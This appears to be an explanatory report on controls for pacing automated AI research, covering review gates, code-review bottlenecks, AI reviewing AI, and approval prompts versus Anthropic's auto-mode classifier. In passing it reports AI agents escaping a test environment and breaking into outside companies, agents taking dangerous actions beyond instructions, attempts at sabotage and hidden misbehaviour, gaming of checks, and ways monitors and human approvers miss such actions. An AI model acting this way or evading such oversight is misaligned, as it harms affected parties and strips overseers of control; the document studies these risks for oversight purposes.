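# Controls for Pacing Automated AI Research and Keeping Humans in the Loop

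## How AI builds AI, and where people can slow it

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to improve AI by writing code, running experiments, analysing results and preparing the training of new models. A few years ago people did nearly all of this work. As of late 2026, AI does much of it at the frontier companies (those with the most capable models), and some of these companies expect to automate the rest by 2028. Many people who build these systems worry that automated research will produce powerful models faster than anyone can check or understand them. They and others have proposed controls to slow this research or keep people in charge of it, including mandatory human review, waiting periods, limits on computing power, audits and laws.

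Most of these controls target capabilities research, which makes AI models more capable, and try to spare research that makes them safer or better understood. The line between the two is hard to draw, and in *How to pace the US frontier*, the forecasting group AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of both.

### Once round the loop

A round of research starts with an idea, for instance that a different mix of training data will make the next model better at mathematics. People still do most of this work. Coding agents are AI systems that write and run code with little supervision. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sorted the output of the company's coding agents into six phases of work defined by the research group Epoch AI: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Agent use had grown in every phase since January, but high-level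 planning was still a very small part of that use.

The next step is turning the idea into code, and AI now does most of this work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to its codebase in May 2026. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share had passed 90% by November.

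The code then runs as an experiment. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. In May 2025 its model averaged a threefold speedup, and in April 2026 a newer one reached about 52-fold. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The size of the speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting program is, so it is a poor guide to how much faster real training gets, but the comparison with the human is fair.

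Analysis is more mixed, because it involves judging what a result means and what to try next. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher had made a poor choice, showed models the work up to that point and had another copy of Claude compare each model's suggestion with the human's choice. The best model won 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% for its November 2025 predecessor. This test favors the models, since Anthropic picked moments where the human had erred. On 127 other moments, where the human had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. OpenAI's figures also show human involvement, with over half of the successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needing at least one human intervention.

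An idea that survives goes into a training run, the expensive step that turns data and computing power into a new model. People approve the large runs, but AI supplies much of what goes into them. It generates and filters data, and it often provides the reward signal, the score that a model learns to raise. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where an employee of a frontier company said he had used AI to make around a thousand practice environments for future models, far more than he could have built himself.

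In the evaluation that follows, AI agents now write many of the test scenarios and summarise the findings, while senior staff and safety committees still decide whether the model is fit for use. The company normally deploys the model internally first, often well before releasing it to the public. There it joins the AI agents already doing research and engineering, and helps build the next model. Pistillo and colleagues note that Anthropic had about 30,000 such agents running at any one time in August 2026, and OpenAI's research organisation went from 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday in mid-August to 5.7 in November.

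People choose the research direction at the start of the loop and make the go/no-go decisions at the end, while AI does more and more of the work in between.

### Recursive self-improvement as a spectrum

Recursive self-improvement means that AI models help to build more capable successors, which then help to build theirs. Epoch AI's scale for this runs from level 0, no AI involvement, to level 5, full autonomy. Anthropic estimates that in August 2026 more than 90% of its research and development work was at level 3 or above, where AI does large chunks of the work under close human direction. The share at level 4, where AI completes most of a task from a high-level request and a person supervises and approves, rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic found no measured category of work at level 5.

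Averages like these can hide differences between lines of research. Pistillo and colleagues point out that AI might already lead every task in one line of research while people remain marginally involved in most work overall.

Full recursive self-improvement, in which no human takes part in or understands the process, is at the far end of the spectrum. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told Axios in May 2026 that a system able to build a better version of itself on request would more likely than not exist by the end of 2028 (*Behind the Curtain*, 2026). Others doubt this. At the July 2025 workshop, participants with strong views tended to expect either rapid progress to a high degree of automation or an early plateau. Toner and colleagues warn that new data may not settle the matter, because each camp interprets the data using its own assumptions about how research works. Progress seems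 to have accelerated somewhat since the workshop. In November 2026, the independent evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's recent progress on well-specified tasks was around twice as fast as before.

How much AI speeds up research depends partly on which steps people still do. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, if AI makes 90% of the work instantaneous and people do the other 10% at their old speed, the whole process runs at most ten times faster. If people do only 5%, the limit is twenty times. As other human steps disappear, each one that remains therefore holds back the overall speed more. This is the basic source of pressure on every control that requires a person to act.

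### Pacing and the July 2026 letter

Pacing means deliberately delaying when AI of a given capability is developed, without necessarily halting development. An open letter of July 28, 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", popularized the term. The letter appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had escaped a test environment and broken into outside companies. More than 1,200 employees of frontier companies had signed by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and the count later reached 1,386. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories were a small minority of the workforce. One tally from the day of publication, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, came to 9.8%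 of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's.

The signatories argued that capabilities might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz thinks this restraint made the letter possible, since people who disagree about the risks can agree to prepare. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose response Mowshowitz reproduces, found the wording too soft and asked how stronger oversight would solve the underlying problem at all.

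The most extreme form of pacing is a pause, in which frontier capabilities stop advancing for a time. The term also covers a wide range of less drastic measures, which is why the think tank IFP calls it vague. IFP proposes specifying which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and setting thresholds for them. When a company crossed a threshold, resources would shift from those activities to safety work or to spreading existing AI more widely. Progress under this approach could still be much faster than it is today.

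### Four things a control can act on

The most familiar control is human approval. A review gate is a point in the research process that work cannot pass until a person has examined and approved it. Companies can put gates almost anywhere in the loop, such as before code enters the codebase or before an agent takes a risky action. Gates are limited by oversight capacity, which is how much AI work the available people and tools can examine properly in a given time. Work can exceed that capacity because it is too difficult for the reviewers or because there is too much of it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) predicts that volume will overwhelm people long before AI produces anything that experts could not understand.

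A control can also restrict which models may do research. The AI Futures Project suggests allowing only models that finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. The newest model would then be unable to help build its successor during that time, and an AI capable of sabotaging research would have to wait longer for the opportunity.

Computing power is a third target. Experiments, training runs and the agents all use it, so limiting the share that goes to capabilities research slows several steps at once without anyone judging individual pieces of work. The company can use the rest to serve customers or do safety research.

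Finally, a control can act on the decision to train or deploy. A company or government may forbid a training run, or the internal use of a finished model, until it has seen certain evidence. Capability thresholds are controls of this kind, as are safety cases, which are structured arguments that a specific system or activity is safe enough to go ahead.

A control on one of these can be offset by changes in another. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments after early evidence of dangerous hacking ability. In the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning, or training by reward, on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Computing power for other models rose enough to offset about 85% of the drop, so the total hardly changed. OpenAI interprets this as researchers finding other uses for the hardware. One week at one company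 is limited evidence, but the incentive to put freed hardware to use is general. Restricting a single model may greatly reduce that model's risks while barely slowing the overall pace of research.

### What "meaningfully in the loop" requires

In 2024 an international group of scientists proposed, as a red line, that no AI system should improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. The proposal does not specify what counts as approval, so a person who clicks "yes" a thousand times a day would satisfy its wording.

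Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, took up the problem after a two-day workshop with 20 participants, and said plainly that "the criteria for meaningful human approval remain unclear". They recommended four safeguards for AI developers:

1. Thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how their systems are trained, tested and assured to be safe, even as AI takes over this work.
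2. Have robust tools to detect internal agents that egregiously misuse computing power, for example by starting unauthorised training runs.
3. Rapidly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks that arise from AI-accelerated research.
4. Have security strong enough to stop outsiders, insiders and the AI systems themselves from stealing critical AI software.

The first two safeguards should be in place by the time agents automate most internal research and engineering. A company has reached that point when giving up its agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. The other two should be ready before AI can rapidly reach catastrophic capabilities with little computing power or human help. Only the first safeguard concerns understanding. Clymer and colleagues add that developers should not rely on AI to assess safety evidence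 without a compelling reason to trust that AI, but they do not explain how anyone would show that a developer understands enough.

Philosophers have studied a similar question, mostly with autonomous weapons in mind. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for such control. The system's behaviour must respond to the relevant reasons of the people in charge, and its outcomes must be traceable to at least one person who understands both the system and their own responsibility for it. Approval gates do not meet the second condition if the people staffing them do not understand what they approve.

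For AI research, this means five practical requirements. First, the approver needs information that the AI under review has not filtered, which is already difficult to get. The OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, whom Bodkin and colleagues quote, said that his colleagues increasingly depend on the models "even to perceive the world" and that he barely looks at raw code himself.

The approver also needs time, which limits how much AI can speed up the whole process, however fast it makes the other steps (Amdahl's law). Anthropic has reported that Claude spends around 80% of the time in its working sessions waiting for human input.

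Competence is less obvious, because it can be eroded by the automation that people are supposed to supervise. Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran randomised experiments with developers learning a new programming library and found that using AI impaired their conceptual understanding, code reading and debugging. The experiments studied people new to a tool, and experts may be less affected, but today's learners will be the reviewers in a few years.

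People also need the power to refuse, which requires that some decisions belong to them and that they can realistically say no despite deadlines and competition. Anthropic has said it is considering human approval for "certain decisions" in AI research, but Pistillo and colleagues observe that it has not said which.

Lastly, reviewers have to refuse some proposals. A review that could not have led to refusal is rubber-stamping, though from the outside it looks the same as careful review of good work. In one trial, people used AI agents that had been covertly assigned to favour a particular option, and they chose that option 86% of the time. A low refusal rate alone doesn't prove rubber-stamping, since the proposals may deserve approval. Pistillo and colleagues therefore suggest planting flawed proposals among the real ones and counting how many the reviewers reject, much as US airport security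 projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray feeds. Companies have had their automated monitors tested in a similar way, but no one has published such a test of the human reviewers behind them.

### Why slowing down is not the same as understanding

Toner and colleagues distinguish two dangers of automated research: people understand and control less of the process, and they have less time to respond to what it produces. Pacing directly gives people more time to respond, but it only creates an opportunity for them to understand and control more of the process.

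Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's agents produce 1,000 pieces of work a week that need careful review, and its staff can review 100. A new rule bars the company from using its latest model for research for six months. If older models keep up the same output, staff still review only one piece in ten, and the backlog grows by 23,400 over 26 weeks. The share reviewed rises only if the rule also cuts output, or if the company uses the six months to train reviewers and build better tools, which the delay alone does not require.

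The timing of a delay also matters. The AI Futures Project calculates that a fixed limit on research computing power would gain most of its extra time while AI is still relatively weak, but time is worth more later, when the risks are higher and more capable AI can help with safety work. People can also use a delay for a good but narrow purpose. After its agents broke out in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and used the time to harden its research environments and extend its monitoring. This made the environments safer, but OpenAI's figures do not measure whether anyone came to understand the models better.

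A company can be required to understand its AI research without a general slowdown. Bodkin and colleagues propose audits that resemble a thesis defence. An independent examiner picks a piece of research, and the people responsible explain it without AI assistance. If they cannot, they must stop developing that piece, and the company must hold back any release that depends on it, until they have corrected the failure. Repeated failures lead to wider suspensions. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published pacing proposal that requires such a demonstration for work to continue.

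## Human review of AI-written code

Software companies already use the kind of review gate that many pacing proposals call for. An engineer submits new code as a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can read, comment on, and approve or reject before it enters the shared codebase. Engineers relied on this process for years before AI wrote much code, so it has a longer track record than other human checks on automated AI research.

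Before coding agents, review kept pace because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it, as Osmani (2026) explains in *Agentic Code Review*. Engineers also learned how the whole system fitted together by reading each other's changes. Coding agents now write a thousand lines in less time than a person needs to read a paragraph. If people stop reading the changes, a company loses a check for errors and one of the ways its staff learn how their systems work.

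### Who writes the code and who checks it

AI's share of new code at Anthropic had passed 90% by November. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. But quantity still matters for human review, because reviewers have to get through all those lines.

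OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in spring 2026 that AI wrote roughly 80% of the company's code (The Next Web, *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code*, 2026). Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn and 25% in 2024 (Semafor, *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated*, 2026). These percentages are hard to compare because Anthropic counts lines merged into its codebase, while Brockman gave a rough estimate. By October, Pichai thought the share was no longer relevant, and Google was tracking productivity and quality instead (Fraga, *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz*, 2026).

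The wider industry seems to be some way behind. In a survey by the code-checking company Sonar, 1,149 professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026).

AI also does much of the checking. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's reviewer model automatically examines every pull request inside the company. Anthropic runs a team of reviewing agents on nearly every pull request. Its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of pull requests receiving substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% once the agents were in use. Part of that rise may be because the agents comment more readily than people do, but it suggests that human reviewers had been letting many problems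 through.

Claude writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and nobody keeps a complete mental model of the product, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). One pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. An engineer could read the final version in the morning but would struggle to retrace the changes that led to it. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic's team combines several layers of automated checks with AI review and asks for human approval depending on risk. The team hopes to spend less time on manual review without letting more faults into the product.

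*Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Google describes its AI-generated code as "approved by engineers". Approval could mean anything from a close reading to a glance. 404 Media's *Google Employees Internally Share Memes About How Its AI Sucks* describes some staff complaining that AI coding makes their jobs harder.

### Whether review is the bottleneck

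Evidence from Anthropic suggests that human review is not keeping up with the volume of code. When the company introduced its reviewing agents, it said that its code output per engineer had tripled in a year and that customers were reporting that many pull requests got a skim rather than a deep read. The evidence from OpenAI is less direct. Its weekly number of pull requests more than doubled between the fourth quarter of 2025 and July 2026, according to a company post summarized in Plushcap's *July 2026 Summaries* (2026). In one OpenAI project, three engineers merged about 1,500 pull requests in five months, or 100 per engineer per month, and human quality checks could not keep up with the agents, according to a second-hand account in The Bitcoin Street Journal's *OpenAI details Codex's improved coding efficiency with new testing harness* (2026).

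Reviewers' load has grown partly because managers used to reject weak ideas before anyone coded them. Companies planned around the high cost of engineering time, as Fiona Fung of Anthropic describes in the company's *Running an AI-native engineering org* (2026). Managers had to choose which ideas were worth an engineer's week. Now that anyone can turn an idea into code, more weak ideas reach reviewers. Harjot Gill, who runs the AI review company CodeRabbit, told Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, that "review is the only gate left". Gill has a commercial interest in this claim, but the argument doesn't depend on his word.

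CodeRabbit also sponsored the survey that Kerner reports, in which the trade publication LeadDev questioned 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe. Of these, 45% said review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in software delivery. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, by Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton, uses a much larger dataset, covering 720,542 engineers at 655 companies from January 2021 to August 2026. In *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, Woodruff (2026) reads their November update as support for his view that AI produces code faster than developers can read it. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes research consistent with this view, in which developers with AI tools wrote much more code than their peers,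 but their output of new software rose by less because the later steps still depended on people.

### Size, time and defects

Epoch AI measured how much work now reaches reviewers at a frontier company. It used three AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would have needed for each of 7,524 pull requests merged into the public codebase of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It added up the estimated hours for each of 41 core contributors on each day they worked. In the second quarter of 2026, the total exceeded 24 hours on 8% of these days, up from 2% a year earlier. It was at least 12 hours on a quarter of them, up from 15%.

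The estimates are rough. For the typical pull request, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest, and the 2025 quarter included only 101 contributor-days. Epoch AI treats the hours as an upper bound on time saved, since without AI the engineers would have built less or built differently. Still, all of this code was merged, so on some days a reviewer faced more than a full day's work from one colleague.

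Good measurements of review time are scarcer. According to Huxiu's *AI编程工具催生"代码大爆炸* (2026), a news article on review backlogs outside the AI companies, AI generates 1,000 lines of code in five minutes, and a person takes about 40 minutes to review them. These figures are a rule of thumb, and a subtle change to a training system could take far longer to check than a thousand routine lines.

The evidence on defects is more reassuring. Jellyfish, the company that supplied Chen and Stratton's data, reported from an earlier version of their study that coding had become faster and code quality did not seem to be suffering. Many Anthropic staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly equal by mid-2026, though not all agreed. Trębacz and colleagues found that fewer merged pull requests at OpenAI later needed a bug fix.

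Even if the number of defects per line stays the same, engineers who merge eight times as much code will have eight times as many defects to find. Unless the code becomes much cleaner or review catches a larger share of the defects, more of them will reach the systems that train and test new models.

### How a queue overwhelms a gate

A review gate can cope for years and then fail after a modest increase in work. In the simplest model of a queue, changes arrive at random, one reviewer handles them, and some take longer than others. The average time a change spends in the system, waiting included, is:

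time in system = time per review ÷ (1 − utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a reviewer's working time needed to review incoming changes. If the average review takes an hour, a change at 80% utilisation takes an average of 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 hours, including the wait. At 95%, it takes 20 hours. The delay quadruples although the workload rises by less than a fifth, because a reviewer who is nearly always busy has little spare time to clear a burst of work.

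When a reviewer's workload exceeds 100% of capacity, the backlog keeps growing. If 48 one-hour reviews arrive in each 40-hour week, the reviewer falls behind by eight a week. After six months, 208 changes are waiting, which is more than five weeks' work.

Half of LeadDev's respondents said that pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI tools. If the number of reviewers and the time per review stay the same, a 25% rise takes a team from using 80% of its review capacity to using all of it. A doubling like OpenAI's would overload any team that had been using more than half of its capacity.

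Companies can keep human review from slowing research. Engineers who no longer write code have more time to read it, so the number of reviewers can grow. Reviewers can also spend less time on each change, which is easier and much harder to notice. To handle three times as many changes with the same staff and the same utilisation, they must cut the time per change by two-thirds. The queue then looks normal and a human still approves every change, but reviewers examine far less. A review gate therefore slows research only if the company protects the time spent on each review.

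### A brake that companies have reason to remove

Amdahl's law gives the size of the brake when reviewers do keep taking their time. Let *h* be the share of the original cycle that people spend on review, and let AI make everything else *k* times faster. Then:

overall speedup = 1 ÷ (*h* + (1 − *h*) ÷ *k*)

Suppose a research cycle takes ten weeks, including two weeks of human review (*h* = 0.2), and AI does the other eight weeks' work ten times faster. The cycle then takes 2 + 0.8 = 2.8 weeks, a speedup of about 3.6. Even if AI did the other work instantly, review would still take two weeks, so the speedup could not exceed five.

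| What changes | Length of cycle | Speedup |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 10 weeks | 1 |
| Other work 10 times faster | 2.8 weeks | 3.6 |
| Other work 20 times faster | 2.4 weeks | 4.2 |
| Other work 10 times faster, review time halved | 1.8 weeks | 5.6 |
| Other work and review both 10 times faster | 1 week | 10 |

In this example, the human review gate adds 1.8 weeks to each cycle compared with AI review. But human review has grown from a fifth of the cycle to about 71%, so halving review time saves more time than doubling the AI's speed. A company that hands review entirely to AI moves 2.8 times as fast as a rival that keeps human reviewers, and the advantage grows as AI gets faster.

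The more human review slows AI research, the more a company gains by removing it. Even a manager who cares about safety could see review as the obvious thing to shorten. Anthropic lists review among the bottlenecks that organisations may need to become good at finding and fixing.

The calculation leaves out two effects. Agents can do other work while a change waits for review, which reduces how much review slows research. But faster AI also sends more work to the same reviewers, and the resulting queues add to the delay.

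### Measuring whether people still oversee the work

Knowing that someone approved each change gives an outsider little evidence of whether a review gate still works. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 metrics that companies could record. Several concern oversight, which they define as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. They care most about the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the work needs and how much it gets. A company with enough capable reviewers may still have a gap, because it may decide not to use their time for review.

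Six of the metrics are especially relevant to human review:

| Metric | What the company records | Feasibility | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight red-teaming | How often its checks catch an AI told to sabotage research | Low to moderate | Tests differ from real work |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | AI's part in decisions such as launching a training run, and how people oversaw it | Low to moderate | Staff may understate AI's role |
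| Researcher time allocation | How staff divide their time, including time spent reviewing AI output | Moderate | Time does not measure attention |
| Oversight retrospectives | Defects in AI output, sorted by the kind of review it received | Low to moderate | Some defects stay hidden |
| Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI to sabotage work or hide misbehaviour | Low to moderate | AI may evade detection |
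| Permission lists | What AI may do, and which actions need human approval | Moderate to high | Practice may differ from the rules |

Permission lists are the easiest to produce and probably the least informative on their own. Chan and colleagues note that staff may grant exceptions freely or approve things with little scrutiny. Time records would help expose this. If the volume of AI-written code triples and the hours spent reviewing it stay the same, either the tools have improved a lot or people are reading less carefully.

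The retrospectives could settle which it is. A company would take a random sample of pull requests, analyses and training logs, note what kind of review each received, and track when defects came to light and how serious they were. If as many defects later surface in changes that people reviewed as in similar changes that nobody reviewed, the human review is achieving little. The changes must be similar because companies send their riskiest work to people, so a raw comparison would make human review look worse than it is. Chan and colleagues rate this metric as requiring the most effort of those they recommend for tracking oversight.

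Most of these measures also record automation only after it has happened, so the warning may come late. Companies would collect the data themselves, and might understate how much they have automated if they expected regulators to intervene. Chan and colleagues suggest that independent bodies corroborate the results or run the surveys. The most sensitive data could go only to auditors or governments.

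### Following the work through summaries

Automated researchers write plans, logs, analyses and long chains of reasoning as well as code. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) estimates how much of this output people could read.

He assumes 10,000 agents, each producing about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second. Together they produce close to a trillion tokens a day. A thousand researchers reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week would average roughly 100 million words a day. The agents would therefore write about 10,000 times as much as the researchers could read. If the number of agents grows in line with the world's computing power, that ratio reaches about a million within four years.

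Lermen's assumed speed is generous, and agents spend some of their time waiting for results. But Anthropic already runs about three times as many agents as he assumes, and 10,000 agents working at a tenth of his assumed speed would still leave a thousandfold gap. Lermen concludes that people can follow this much research only through summaries, which AI would have to write. At a ratio of 10,000 to one, the summary of a 100,000-word book would be ten words long.

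Nobody reads everything human researchers think and write. The head of a large laboratory works from short reports, and most of what AI agents produce consists of failed attempts that no one needs to see. This weakens the claim that people must read everything. But the head of a laboratory can question staff who did the work and understand it, and an automated laboratory may have no such people. Readers also can't tell from a summary alone what the AI left out, and people tend to check less as a system keeps proving right.

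AI is not yet reliable at this kind of selection. Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own research, and they struggled to pick out the key findings (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, November 2026).

### Whether AI can review AI

The usual reply to these concerns is that AI review can grow as fast as AI code writing, and some good evidence supports this. Checking a change often takes less work than writing it, because a reviewer needs to find only one thing wrong. Trębacz and colleagues found that OpenAI's reviewer caught a large share of known serious bugs using a small fraction of the compute spent writing the code. It caught more critical problems, with fewer false alarms, when it could access the whole codebase and run code.

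Anthropic examined the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai and found that its automated reviewer would have caught roughly a third of them before they reached users. That is impressive, because expert engineers had written the code and missed those bugs. But the reviewer would have missed the rest, and the test provides little evidence of how well Claude finds faults in code that Claude wrote.

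OpenAI's AI code reviewer commented on 36% of pull requests that Codex had written entirely, and 46% of those comments led the author to change the code, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. The comments on AI-written code may have been less useful, or engineers may have paid less attention to code they had not written. In a more controlled test using bugs that people had already confirmed, the reviewer consistently found a larger share of the bugs in human-written code than in AI-written code. Its performance on AI-written code also fell faster when it had less computing power for reasoning.

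OpenAI also designed the reviewer to leave some possible bugs unreported. Engineers ignore a tool that raises too many false alarms, so the company accepted more missed bugs in exchange for comments that people trust. Under its formula, a comment is worth making only if the expected saving exceeds the cost of checking it plus the expected cost of a false alarm. This trade-off is sensible for a tool that assists human reviewers, but it becomes more dangerous if people take a lack of comments as proof that the code is safe. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk.

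The writer and the reviewer may also share blind spots. At OpenAI they are the same model given different tasks. If two reviewers each miss 30% of bugs and their mistakes are independent, only 9% of bugs get past both. If they miss exactly the same bugs, 30% get past both and the second review adds nothing. Using a different company's model for the review might help, though models trained on similar data could still make similar mistakes.

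In Epoch AI's November study, models preferred their own output to better human work, which is another reason for caution. The study used research tasks, whereas a code reviewer can run tests that don't depend on its taste. But much of AI research has no such test. A reviewer has to judge whether an experiment supports its conclusion, and a bias towards AI-produced work would favour the output under review. Among LeadDev's respondents, 47% said their organisations already rely on AI agents to review the code those agents wrote, while only 14% had clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code.

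Deliberate sabotage would be harder still to catch. Lermen points out that automated oversight needs a trustworthy AI overseer, which alignment research is still trying to build. OpenAI watches for signs that its model has learned to game its own checks, but it has no clean way to measure this directly, so it relies on proxies such as how often the reviewer finds useful problems. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that models' visible reasoning, which overseers can read for signs of bad intent, is becoming less useful for oversight.

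AI review is most useful for directing scarce human attention. Osmani has agents sort the changes submitted to his projects, and the Claude Code team sets human approval requirements according to risk. This can preserve careful review of the most important changes if the sorting is right. But if an AI decides which changes are low-risk and mislabels a risky one, whether by mistake or to deceive, no person reviews it. A company can guard against this by having people regularly examine a random sample of the changes marked as safe and giving them enough time to find what the AI missed.

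## Approval prompts and autonomy granted in stages

Unlike code review, which happens after an agent has finished writing, a permission prompt stops the agent before it acts. When a coding agent is about to run a command, change a file or contact an outside server, it shows a person the proposed action and waits for a yes or no. This is about as direct as human control of an agent gets. In 2026 Anthropic published detailed figures on how people use these prompts.

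### How people answer the prompts

Claude Code originally asked by default before running commands or modifying files. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%. Most commands are harmless, so even a careful reviewer would accept most of them. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests that people do read and refuse when the question seems worth their time. Plans also leave more room for differences of taste, so closer attention probably explains only part of the higher rejection rate.

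By June, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without an approval prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

Users also grant more autonomy as they gain experience. According to notes at jc-aiwiki on an Anthropic study from February 2026, new users let Claude run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 or more sessions did so in over 40%. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the study as reposted by The Greek Courier, interprets this as a steady build-up of trust, though some users may have been changing a default they never liked. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5% for beginners. They seem to have moved from approving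 each step to watching Claude work and stepping in when needed. This works well enough for mistakes that a person can undo, but interrupting Claude after it has deleted a database is too late.

### What Anthropic put in the prompts' place

Anthropic concluded that users tired of approval prompts were turning to a setting that skips all permission checks. The safer alternative was a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent can do little damage, but sandboxes need constant configuration and break when the agent needs network access. Anthropic's replacement, auto mode, has another AI model decide whether a risky action may go ahead.

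The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check, because people can review and reverse the edits later. Most other actions go to the classifier, a model that decides whether to allow them. It first makes a quick decision, leaning towards blocking, and reasons at length only about the actions it flags. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to make a bad decision. If an action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer approach. A person has to step in after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

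In the March tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for Anthropic staff. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had tried something dangerous that went beyond its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user said earlier as consent. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the change's history. Anthropic said at the time that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

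The August figures compare auto mode with actual human review. A research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers use Claude Code in a test environment and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers caught only six of the 116 that auto mode missed, so having a typical tester review the commands the classifier allowed would have reduced the misses to 110.

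The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so the experiment may understate how careful people are with code they care about. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm. Still, both results favour the classifier, and the artificial setting can't easily explain such a large gap in the experiment.

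Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans on August 14. Anthropic has a commercial reason to favor it, since business customers who adopted it ship about 25% more pull requests. If the switch caused all of that difference, approval prompts had reduced those users' output by a fifth.

Anthropic's staff also use auto mode by default, so most individual steps in automated AI research at one of the leading AI companies no longer wait for a person's approval. In one internal session, an agent tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have stopped training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

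### Why approval decays

Habituation means responding less and less to something that keeps happening without consequence. In Anthropic's experiment, testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Automation bias is the tendency to go along with a machine's suggestion even when other evidence points against it. A permission prompt encourages this because the agent has already chosen an action and the person needs a reason to object. The agent usually has more information about the task by then, so deferring to it is often sensible, but people can't easily tell when it isn't.

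The third cause is rarity. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers look for tools in artificial baggage scans. The volunteers missed about 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did.

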